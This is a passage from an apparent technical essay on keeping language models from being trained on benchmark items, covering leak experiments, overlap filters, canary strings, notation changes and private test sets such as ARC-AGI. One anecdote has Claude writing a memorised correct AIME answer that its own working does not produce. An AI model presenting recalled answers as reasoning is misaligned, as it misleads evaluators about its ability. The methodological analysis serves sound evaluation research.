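The evaluator also has to know which items the model has seen, and outsiders can rarely find this out for a commercial model. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on randomly chosen items. *LeakScale* (2026) did this with four combinations of model family and subject. Exposure raised accuracy on the exact questions by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points. *LeakScale* also has two other versions of each question. One is a paraphrase, and the other changes the structure but keeps the underlying problem, much as encoding a board does.

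Training on an item doesn't guarantee that the model benefits from it. *CleanScore* (2026), which ran a similar test with leaked and fresh wordings, required leaked items to improve by at least five percentage points more than the others before interpreting the results. In one study, the leaked items did 22 points worse than the others on this measure, so the study didn't meet the requirement.

Selecting items by whether the model improved on them is also a mistake, because an item that improves in one wording is likely to improve in another, whether or not it has leaked. In another *CleanScore* study, the model correctly answered 25 leaked items after training that it had previously got wrong, and its accuracy on fresh wordings of those items rose by 40 percentage points. The same calculation for items that hadn't leaked gave a rise of 25 points, and the difference between the two wasn't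 statistically significant. The 40-point rise is therefore not strong evidence that memory carried over to the new wording.

The two-by-two test can miss contamination that helps with both groups. In the MuSR experiment, for example, comparing the two halves of the benchmark would have shown almost no advantage from exposure, because training on one half helped about as much with the other. A model trained on many ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe boards might also lose some of the benefit of that training when the symbols change, even on positions it has never seen. In the test results, this loss would look like difficulty reading the new symbols.

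Finally, the test needs many items because its result combines the errors of four scores. With 100 items in each group, the 15-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 19 points if a model's answers to the two versions of an item were unrelated. The margin would be smaller if the model tended to get both versions right or both wrong, but a benchmark with a few dozen boards would still be too small. With 1,000 items in each group, the margin would be at most about six points.

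## Overlap filters and canary strings

The two-by-two test only works if the evaluator knows which items the model has seen. Developers can find out by searching their own training data, and if they search before training, they can remove the test items. They can search for text that matches the items or for a marker that the benchmark's creators put in its files. ASCII encoding can defeat the search for matching text but doesn't affect the search for a marker.

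### Searching for copied text

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of text, most of it from the web, and used it to check 24 benchmarks. Their program cuts each question into overlapping windows of 50 characters, with a new window starting at every word. It then works out what share of the windows occur somewhere in the corpus:

η = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[count(s) > 0]

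S is the set of windows, |S| is the number of windows, and count(s) is how often the window s occurs in the corpus. The term 1[count(s) > 0] is 1 if the window occurs at least once and 0 otherwise. A question is "clean" if η is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or more. If 34 of a question's 40 windows occur in the corpus, η is 85%, so the question is dirty.

In a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, 27.7% were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a cleaned collection of web pages up to 2022. That collection predates the 2024 edition of AIME, a school mathematics competition, and none of the edition's 30 questions were dirty in it. Three of them were dirty in a web crawl from January 2025.

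Xu and colleagues also had a language model sort the matches. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with their answers, in the same form as in the benchmark. In the January 2025 crawl, only 58% did, and another 30.2% appeared without an answer. The program usually compares only the questions, so a dirty rating doesn't show that the answer leaked too.

A clean rating applies only to the text that the program searched. The program found none of HumanEval's 164 problems in the January 2025 crawl and one in a later crawl, yet Baidu's ERNIE model could reproduce nearly the whole test. ERNIE may have learned the test from code collections or other datasets outside these crawls, or from slightly altered copies, which the search would miss because it is exact and case-sensitive.

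The filter for *K2-Horizon* scores each document separately, whereas the formula above can count windows from many unrelated pages. It works in five steps:

1. Split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage to read.
2. Build an index of the eight-token sequences in the items.
3. Look for these sequences in every training document.
4. Extend each match token by token to see how far it continues.
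5. Score the overlap, and delete the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher.

Rare sequences add more to the score than common ones, and short items have to match more closely than long ones. A page that copies only the question scores lower than one that also copies the answer.

About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches scored 0.95 or higher. Most leaked items may be near-exact copies, but the filter starts from identical eight-token sequences, so it will find few other kinds of copies, such as paraphrases and translations. The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Anyone who tests the models on one of the others would have to check for leaks separately.

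Several filters combined can still miss rewritten test items. In its report on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes three filters. The first drops documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. The second compares 20-token sequences and drops documents that overlap with a test by more than 40%. The third searches for canary strings. Rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still got through, and Anthropic says differences in formatting can cause its filters to miss such documents.

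One sign of the leak was a correct answer that didn't follow from the model's working. The question asked for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, with the numerator and denominator added together. Claude subtracted the empty set when its formula had already excluded it, and got 27,903/32,768. These two numbers add up to 60,671, but Claude wrote 237, the right answer, which it had probably memorised.

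### Boards and windows

A board can be too short to fill even one 50-character window. This Tic-Tac-Toe grid takes 29 characters, including the two line breaks:

```
X | . | O
. | X | .
O | . | .
```

Liga and Pasetto added a row of nine dashes between the lines, which brings the board to 49 characters. ChildPlay's five-by-five Battleship board, with a space between squares, is also 49 characters long.

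If there are no windows, the formula divides by zero. Xu and colleagues' program evidently handles short questions in some other way, because it falsely matched the 28-character question "Where do you buy vegetables?" to the same sentence in an unrelated dialogue. A search for a 29-character board could also produce a false match, since any page about Tic-Tac-Toe might show that position without copying it from a benchmark or giving the best move.

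Filters that count tokens have a similar problem. Without bars or spaces, this board may be only five tokens long, with one token for each row and each line break. It would then be too short to contain an eight-token sequence, let alone a 20-token one.

Most prompts also include the rules, which can cause both false positives and false negatives. Suppose a prompt has 100 windows, and 90 of them lie entirely within the rules. Once the rules are in the corpus, at least 90% of the windows match, regardless of the board. The filter would mark every item dirty, including newly generated boards.

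Suppose a tutorial shows one of the benchmark's 29-character boards and gives the best move, but explains the game in different words from the prompt. The board is too short to fill a window, so every window that includes part of it also includes some of the prompt's wording. None of these windows match the tutorial, so the filter misses the leaked board. A filter for game benchmarks would work better if it ignored the rules and compared the board and its answer.

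Larger boards have plenty of windows, but many of the windows may be nearly empty. For example, a 15-by-15 matrix of 0s with a three-by-three square of 1s in the middle has 200 windows if the digits are separated by spaces and each counts as a word. Of those windows, 143 contain only 0s. One unrelated page with a 15-column table of zeros would match all 143, giving an η of 71.5%, which counts as suspicious. If the square is in the top-left corner instead, 167 windows contain only 0s and η is 83.5%, which counts as dirty, even if nobody has ever published that matrix.

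The K2 Team's method should handle blank areas better because it gives common sequences less weight. But giving rare sequences more weight doesn't help when someone changes the notation, because the copy of the board then contains none of the original's sequences.

### How encoding hides a copy

The top row of the noughts and crosses board changed from "X.O" to "&=7" in the new symbols, and the two versions of the board share no characters except line breaks. If someone used a program to rewrite test items in this way and added them to a training set with their answers, a filter built from the original items would not find them.

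The same thing can happen without anyone intending it. Here is a simple chess position in FEN, the standard one-line notation:

```
6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/5PPP/3R2K1 w - - 0 1
```

And here is the same position as a grid:

```
......k.
.....ppp
........
........
........
........
.....PPP
...R..K.
```

White wins at once by moving the rook to the top row. The longest character sequence the two versions share is a row of three pawns. If a benchmark uses the grid and the training data contains the FEN string with its solution, a filter built from the benchmark won't flag the FEN string. The developer can truthfully report no matches, and readers may conclude that the test is clean.

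A model may still be able to connect the two versions, as most models did with FEN and English in Hu and colleagues' lenient test. Encoding can therefore hide a leaked solution from the filter without preventing the model from using it.

Developers could convert all boards to a common form before comparing them. For chess, this could be FEN, if a program can recognise a block of characters as a chess position. For boards in arbitrary symbols, the program could replace the first symbol with "a", the next new symbol with "b", and so on. Both "X.O" and "&=7" would then become "abc", and the whole board would become "abc bab cbb" in either version.

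This would cause many false matches on small boards. A nine-square grid with at most three different symbols can have only 3,281 such patterns, and a large corpus probably contains most of them. The method also gives two positions the same pattern if they differ only in having X and O swapped, even though the best move may be different in each.

### What a canary string does

A canary string doesn't depend on what the item looks like. In this example, the marker on the last line is invented:

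```
X.O
.X.
O..
Best move for X: 9
EXAMPLE-CANARY-4d81b7e09c52
```

A developer can filter with the marker by searching the training data for it and dropping every document that contains it. This doesn't require a copy of the test, and it works whether the board uses Xs and Os or "&" and "7". But the developer has to know the string, search all the data for it and be willing to lose whole documents. Benchmark authors can ask for this but can't enforce it. The marker also has to stay with the item, so the filter will miss a blog post that copies only the board.

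Detection happens after training and doesn't require the developer to cooperate with filtering. An outsider asks the model for the string without giving it web search. If the model produces the string from memory, the training data probably included text containing it. In an informal test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the first attempt was useless because the chatbot looked the answer up online. On another site, which the tester hoped gave the model no tools, the model produced the BIG-bench canary at the third prompt.

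A developer can easily defeat detection by deleting the canary string and keeping the rest of the file. The model then trains on the test items without learning the string.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, give a precise rule for deciding whether a model has reproduced a canary. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently according to their names. Its canary has 28 characters. A program first looks for an exact copy in the model's output, ignoring capitalisation and extra spaces. It then moves a 28-character window along the output and calculates:

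similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn the window into the canary) / 28

An edit inserts, deletes or changes one character. The program reports a reproduction if the similarity reaches 0.85, which allows up to four edits. Morla and colleagues ran the program on 528 texts that models wrote from prompts without the canary. It reported no reproductions, and the highest similarity was 0.308.

This test doesn't rule out a lucky guess, because only the last six characters of the canary are arbitrary. The first 22 consist of the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that knew this pattern could write those 22 and guess the six hexadecimal digits that follow. Two correct digits would be enough to reach the threshold, and a random guess would get at least two right about 5% of the time. A longer random string would solve this problem.

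Morla and colleagues call their canary a tripwire rather than a test for contamination. If a model produces the string, it appeared in the model's training data or prompt, but the model may not have memorised any answers. The canary can also miss contamination, because a model may have trained on paraphrased items that never carried the string.

### The BIG-bench canary

BIG-bench introduced the best-known canary, a long hexadecimal string, in 2022. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, many later benchmarks included this string in their own canaries. A developer who filtered for the original would remove those benchmarks too. Bloggers writing about AI evaluation have also added the string to their posts.

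A blog entry, *Canary Contamination in GPT-4*, summarises tests from October 2024 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training as an assistant, reproduced the canary string. GPT-4-base also perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested.

One of the four was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the grid puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Writing the puzzles as grids of digits evidently didn't keep the task's files out of the training data. But the summary mentions only code, so GPT-4-base may not have memorised any of the puzzles or their solutions.

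*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to the list of models that can produce the string. They couldn't plausibly have guessed it, but they could have learned it from a page that quotes it without containing test items, such as a discussion of canaries. Reproducing the string therefore doesn't prove that a model trained on test items.

How much it does suggest depends on the model:

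- **GPT-4:** The case for contamination is strong even without the canary. Besides the recalled code, OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, and it decided not to test GPT-4 on the benchmark.
- **Gemini 3 Pro:** The canary is weak evidence because Google doesn't filter for it. Pages that merely quote the string would have stayed in the training data unless another filter removed them.
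- **Claude Opus 4.5:** Anthropic says it drops documents that contain the BIG-bench canary, which should include pages that only quote it. Some text with the string must have got past the filter or entered the training data by another route. A line break in the middle of the string could hide it from an exact search, but Anthropic's public statements don't settle what happened.

Failing to produce the string doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the benchmark either. In the informal test of Llama, the tester also asked GPT-4o-mini about "BIG-BENCH", and it made up a string. It usually recognised the benchmark when the question said "BIG-bench", so capitalisation can affect the result.

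### Question text or canary

Google filters its training data for the text of benchmark questions. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that this is weaker than filtering for canaries. Google could overlook a benchmark, and the filter could miss a model's written reasoning about a test problem or experts' discussion of the answer.

A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini disagreed, saying that Google's method is the stronger of the two and should catch both the reasoning and the discussion, with or without a canary. The commenter would still prefer to use both.

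The commenter is probably right about ordinary questions in English, because people often quote a question without its canary. For boards the case is weaker, since the same position can appear in many notations. This is how each method would handle a few kinds of document:

| Document | Filter for question text | Filter for canary |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark file with its canary | Finds it if the developer has listed the benchmark | Finds it |
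| Forum post that quotes the question without the canary | Usually finds it | Misses it |
| Board in new symbols, with the canary | Misses it | Finds it |
| Board in new symbols, without the canary | Misses it | Misses it |
| Article that quotes only the canary | Correctly keeps it | Removes it unnecessarily |

### Combining a canary with encoding

Authors put a canary string in a document to ask developers to leave it out of their training data. If developers train on the document anyway, the string may leave a trace in the model. Writing boards as ASCII text serves neither purpose. A developer who finds a file of text boards can't tell that its author wants it left out, and a model's ability to draw a Tic-Tac-Toe grid doesn't show that it trained on the file, because it could have learned to do so from thousands of other pages.

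Canary strings work well with encoding because they make up for one of its main drawbacks, which is that a benchmark written in unusual symbols is hard to find by its text. A canary in every file makes the benchmark easy to find. If the benchmark has a generator, it should write the canary into each file of boards it creates, because a canary that appears only in the generator's code won't protect boards that somebody else uses the generator to produce and then posts.

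Records of models playing the games need the canary string too, since they contain both boards and moves. Anthropic recommends adding canaries to model responses as well as to the tests. The canary should stay out of the prompt, though, because a model that recognises it could tell it is being tested.

Authors can also encrypt the answers they publish, so that a crawler that copies the file without the key doesn't collect usable answers. This protection doesn't rely on developers to run a filter. For a solved game such as Tic-Tac-Toe, authors would have to encrypt the boards as well, because anyone can read an ASCII board and calculate the best move. However, the corrections to BrowseComp scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 show that encryption doesn't always protect public answers from models with web access.

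## Test sets kept private

Overlap filters and canary strings rely on developers to clean their own training data. A benchmark's owner can avoid this by never publishing the test items, but then only the owner can run the test.

### Where the items go

Suppose the noughts and crosses board used earlier is an item in a private test. The owner sends the model the board and the rules, and the model replies "9". A program on the owner's computer compares the reply with the stored answer and awards a point. The owner publishes the total, and the developer never receives the answer key.

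The model's developer may still receive the questions. Most of the leading commercial models run only on their developers' servers, so the test's owner has to send each prompt there through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. The developer then has a copy of every question, at least briefly, and could store it. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, the owner can run the test on its own computers, and the questions never leave them.

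A stored question is almost as useful as a question stored with its answer if the answer is easy to work out. Anyone who finds the noughts and crosses board in a server log can see that 9 is the winning move. Unusual symbols don't prevent this, because the logged prompt also explains what they mean.

### The four sets of ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It has the same kind of grid puzzles as the first version, but they take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists four sets:

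| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone | Learning the format |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | 120 | The owner and, during a test, the model's provider | Scoring commercial models |
| Private | 120 | The owner and a few trusted partners | Final contest scores |

Chollet and colleagues give a different count from eWeek's, with 400 public training puzzles and no public evaluation set. eWeek's figures are more consistent with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the benchmark. It puts ARC-AGI-2's ratio of public to private puzzles at about ten to one.

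ARC Prize, the non-profit that owns the benchmark, uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. A model gets two attempts at each answer grid and by default has no tools. ARC Prize keeps web search off because a model's queries could leak private puzzles. It also requires every provider to agree not to retain data from the test. It acknowledges that some puzzles may still leak over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private. Releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year limits the effect of any leaks.

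According to the news article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, and some evaluators responded by withholding their private prompts. ARC Prize lists a score for Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-2, so ARC Prize presumably agreed on separate terms with Anthropic.

Contestants in ARC Prize's annual competition upload their code to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, where it runs on the private set of puzzles without internet access. This keeps the puzzles from reaching a developer's servers, but it also prevents contestants from using models that run only on those servers, such as GPT and Claude.

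The 2025 contest used the semi-private set for its running standings and the private set for the final ranking, under the rules described by Chollet and colleagues. Using separate sets matters because contestants can learn from their scores alone. The 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries, about ten each. If a team enters ten versions of a system, each with an independent 20% chance of solving any given puzzle, the best of the ten will score about 26% on average, and the gain over 20% is luck. Ranking the teams on a set that gave no feedback during the contest removes that advantage.

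ARC Prize's 2026 rules also require contestants to publish their code before they receive their official private scores. Other people can then check the code for stored answers.

### The latest scores

Leading models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2. The table gives scores in per cent for three of them. Most of the scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, but those for the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

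| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 49.8 | 97.5 |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses the developer's own methods to preserve the model's reasoning between turns and shorten long histories. The gap between the two columns therefore comes from what the model retains during the test, not from exposure during training.

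The ARC-AGI-3 scores aren't the share of games that a model finished. They compare the number of actions it took on each level with a human baseline h:

level score = (h / actions taken by the model)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops one very quick solution from inflating the total.

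When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Direct contamination from public files can't easily explain the later rise to 100%, because the semi-private games were never public. But the companies' servers received the games during earlier tests, so the games could have leaked that way.

There is some evidence that models work out the rules of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them. A model that remembered the solutions would have less need to do this. But a model that had practised on thousands of similar games might also be very good at writing rules like these.

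The ARC-AGI-2 contest results show that a system can score highly without any leak through an API. Yi-Chia Chen's entry solved 91.25% of the private set in 2026, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%, and three other teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score came from an offline test on hidden puzzles. We can't infer from Chen's result how the commercial models got their scores.

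### Practising for a secret test

A developer can prepare a model for a private test without access to any of its questions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method. The developer asks a model to write new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning behind the correct ones. After millions of puzzles, almost any puzzle in the private set will resemble one the model has trained on.

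ARC Prize believes this has happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, but its main published evidence is Gemini's use of the colour names, discussed earlier. The winners of the 2025 contest did openly rely on synthetic puzzles. They also trained their model further on each puzzle's examples during the test, so their score doesn't show how much the synthetic puzzles contributed.

Whether such practice counts as contamination depends on what the test is for. ARC-AGI is supposed to measure how well a system handles kinds of problems it hasn't prepared for, so training on a million practice puzzles defeats its purpose. If a benchmark is only meant to measure skill at Connect Four, a high score that comes from practice is still valid.

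According to eWeek, ARC-AGI-2's three evaluation sets were designed to follow the same distribution so that their scores are comparable. A model that has memorised public puzzles should score higher on them than on the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize watches the gap between the two scores. If the gap narrows, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked. This check has become less useful as scores have risen, because a model that solves 95.8% of the semi-private set can score at most 4.2 points higher on the public one.

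ARC Prize also compares the two scores before it verifies a system submitted by an outside researcher. For ARC-AGI-2, the scores must be within three percentage points of each other. With 120 puzzles in each set, a system that had an even chance of solving each puzzle would get scores more than three points apart about two times in three. A failed check is therefore poor evidence of overfitting unless the system solves nearly all of the puzzles or nearly none.

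For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize stopped matching the sets closely. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones, and the hidden games use many mechanics that don't appear in the public ones. Early trials supported this decision. ARC Prize hired researchers to build special harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Preparing for known games can evidently help a lot with some new games and not at all with others.

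### Hiding which game it is

Developers can't generate practice items if they don't know what the test is about. *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch won't say which game. A program plays random games to the middle stage and keeps positions with a single best move. The model receives each position as text and submits a move, which another program converts to the game's standard notation and compares with the answer. Illegal moves count as wrong. Epoch doesn't publish the prompt, any example positions or the models' transcripts.

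ChildPlay names its games openly and relies on the notation to make the boards unfamiliar to the model. Epoch instead keeps the game's identity from people who might train a model for it, but it has to tell the model enough about the game to choose a move. The model can therefore still use whatever it learned about the game from the web. Whenever Epoch tests a model through an API, the prompts also pass through the developer's servers, and an employee who read a single prompt could probably identify the game.

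The design closely follows that of Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), which also has 100 positions with a single best move but keeps very little private. In that benchmark, each side's first six moves are random, and the chess program Stockfish then plays on at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then looks for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed. The generator discards most positions whose best move is an obvious capture. The model is given the position in FEN.

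Epoch published the prompt and the generator for *Chess Puzzles*, along with records of some models' answers. A developer could use the generator to produce any number of practice positions, and *KinGPT*, the chess model described earlier, shows how much practice on similar puzzles can improve even a tiny model. At launch in December 2025, every leading model scored below 40%.

Openness also had benefits. Five chess players each tried a sample of about 20 positions, and the best two got 75% right, which gives readers a sense of the difficulty. In October 2026, an outside organisation, Generality Labs, audited the benchmark and found that several Claude configurations often ran out of tokens before submitting an answer, and that a model used to extract answers occasionally made mistakes. Epoch changed the procedure and reran the test on every model it could. An outsider could hardly have found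 similar problems in *Mystery Game Puzzles* without Epoch's help.

Comparing scores on the two benchmarks provides another check. If one model did much better than its rivals at chess but no better at the mystery game, its developer might have trained it specifically on chess puzzles. Its training data might also just have included more text about chess. Chance could explain some of the gap too, since a score near 50% on 100 positions has a margin of error of about ten points.

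### Hiding the cards

TCG-Bench is a new trading card game that keeps part of its content secret. In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) argue that generating new positions for a familiar game isn't enough, because the best strategies stay the same and are widely available online. They also found Zork and other text adventures in C4, a widely used web corpus.

Alrashed and colleagues published a card game engine that handles turns, card types and winning conditions. Each player starts with ten life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. Champions attack repeatedly, Spells work once, and Tricks depend on conditions. Alrashed's team kept 30 cards private for the official test and released a separate set for practice. ChildPlay makes a similar split in Guess-the-SMILES, where the source code is private but anyone can request drawings.

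Alrashed and colleagues withhold the code for each card, but they give the models its description because a model needs to know what a card does before it can play it. They can test a downloadable model without the descriptions leaving their control. They also tested GPT, Gemini and Grok models through APIs, which sent the descriptions to outside servers.

The opponent estimates how good each legal move is by playing k random games from the position that follows it:

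score(m) = (1/k) × Σ outcome(sᵢ)

Here m is the move and outcome(sᵢ) is the result of the i-th random game. The opponent picks the move with the highest score, so it gets stronger as k increases. These are the average win rates of the 17 models that Alrashed and colleagues tested:

| Random games per move (k) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' win rate | 35.8% | 24.3% | 13.1% | 10.7% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

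The models include Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 Mini, which are well behind today's best models. Some of their losses also came from formatting. The program that read their answers played a random move if it couldn't find a legal one between the required markers. Win rates rose considerably when Alrashed and colleagues used a more forgiving program.

To measure contamination, the researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 2,000 records of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples. Its win rate against the k = 5 opponent rose from 16% to 30%. They present this as the kind of inflation that private cards prevent. But they also say the model didn't need the exact test games to improve, and anyone can produce similar training records with the public engine and cards. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting or real skill at the game. Training another copy on random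 moves in the same format would help separate these explanations.

If the private cards leak, Alrashed and colleagues can replace them without changing the engine. They expect scores from before and after the change to remain comparable, but their own results cast doubt on this. The public cards turned out to be harder than the private ones. Against the k = 2 opponent, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of its games with the private cards but only about 19% with the public ones. A new private set could shift every score by a similar amount, so they would need to run some of the same models on both the old and new sets before comparing results.

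### What secrecy leaves open

Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set prevents only direct contamination, and only while the set stays isolated. The designs above differ mainly in how they handle other kinds of contamination. New games such as TCG-Bench avoid most derivative contamination because there is no older material to learn from. Distributional contamination remains possible wherever developers can produce lookalike data, and hiding the game's identity is meant to prevent this.

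Keeping a test set private helps against some acquired contamination, since a model can't find answers on the web if nobody has posted them. It doesn't help if the answer file is on the same computer as the model.

Keeping test sets private also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says that the public games are easier than the private ones. In its testing policy, it says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that researchers should expect higher semi-private scores. Whether a high semi-private score is a warning sign depends on which statement is right, and only someone with access to both sets can check.

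Access to private testing is also limited. To qualify for ARC Prize's official leaderboard, a commercial API generally needs more than $10 million in monthly revenue. Smaller developers can post unverified scores on a community leaderboard, and ARC Prize checks only a few of those. Testing more models would cost more and expose the hidden puzzles to more companies.

Finally, everyone has to trust the owner of a private test set. ARC Prize has disclosed that some of its funding comes from the AI companies whose models it tests, including five that donated towards ARC-AGI-3. It says donors get no access to hidden puzzles and no influence over results, and staff with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. A panel of academics reviews the testing policy but not each result.

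Outsiders can check some of the owner's conduct from what it publishes. The policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, but ARC Prize reported costs of $17,332 to $48,090 for GPT-6 Astra's runs at medium reasoning effort or above. The limit may be out of date or may not apply to ARC-AGI-3. Overspending wouldn't inflate a score through contamination, but outsiders can check costs much more easily than promises about who sees the puzzles.

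### Four defences compared

The table below compares ASCII encoding with the other three defences. The defences can be combined, for example by adding a canary string to a private test set in case it leaks.

| Defence | What it prevents | Whom it relies on | Does it survive publication? | Can anyone detect a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII encoding | Recall of an exact answer, if the notation is unfamiliar and the model can't connect it with the original | The benchmark's author, to choose a notation that is rare in training data | No, because the encoded boards can enter training data like any other text | Rarely, because overlap filters miss copies in other notations |
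| Canary string | Training on files that carry the marker | Developers, to filter for it, and anyone who copies the files, to keep it attached | Yes, but copies without the marker escape | Sometimes, if a model reproduces the string, though this doesn't prove that it saw the items |
| Fresh generation | Memorisation of particular test items | The owner, to use new seeds and a generator with enough variety | Yes for the rules and generator, but not for items already published | Partly, by comparing scores on old and new items of equal difficulty |
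| Held-back set | Direct contamination from public copies | The owner, to guard the items and score fairly, and API providers, to delete the prompts | No, so the owner has to replace any items that leak | Rarely by outsiders, although the owner can compare scores with those on a public or newly written set |
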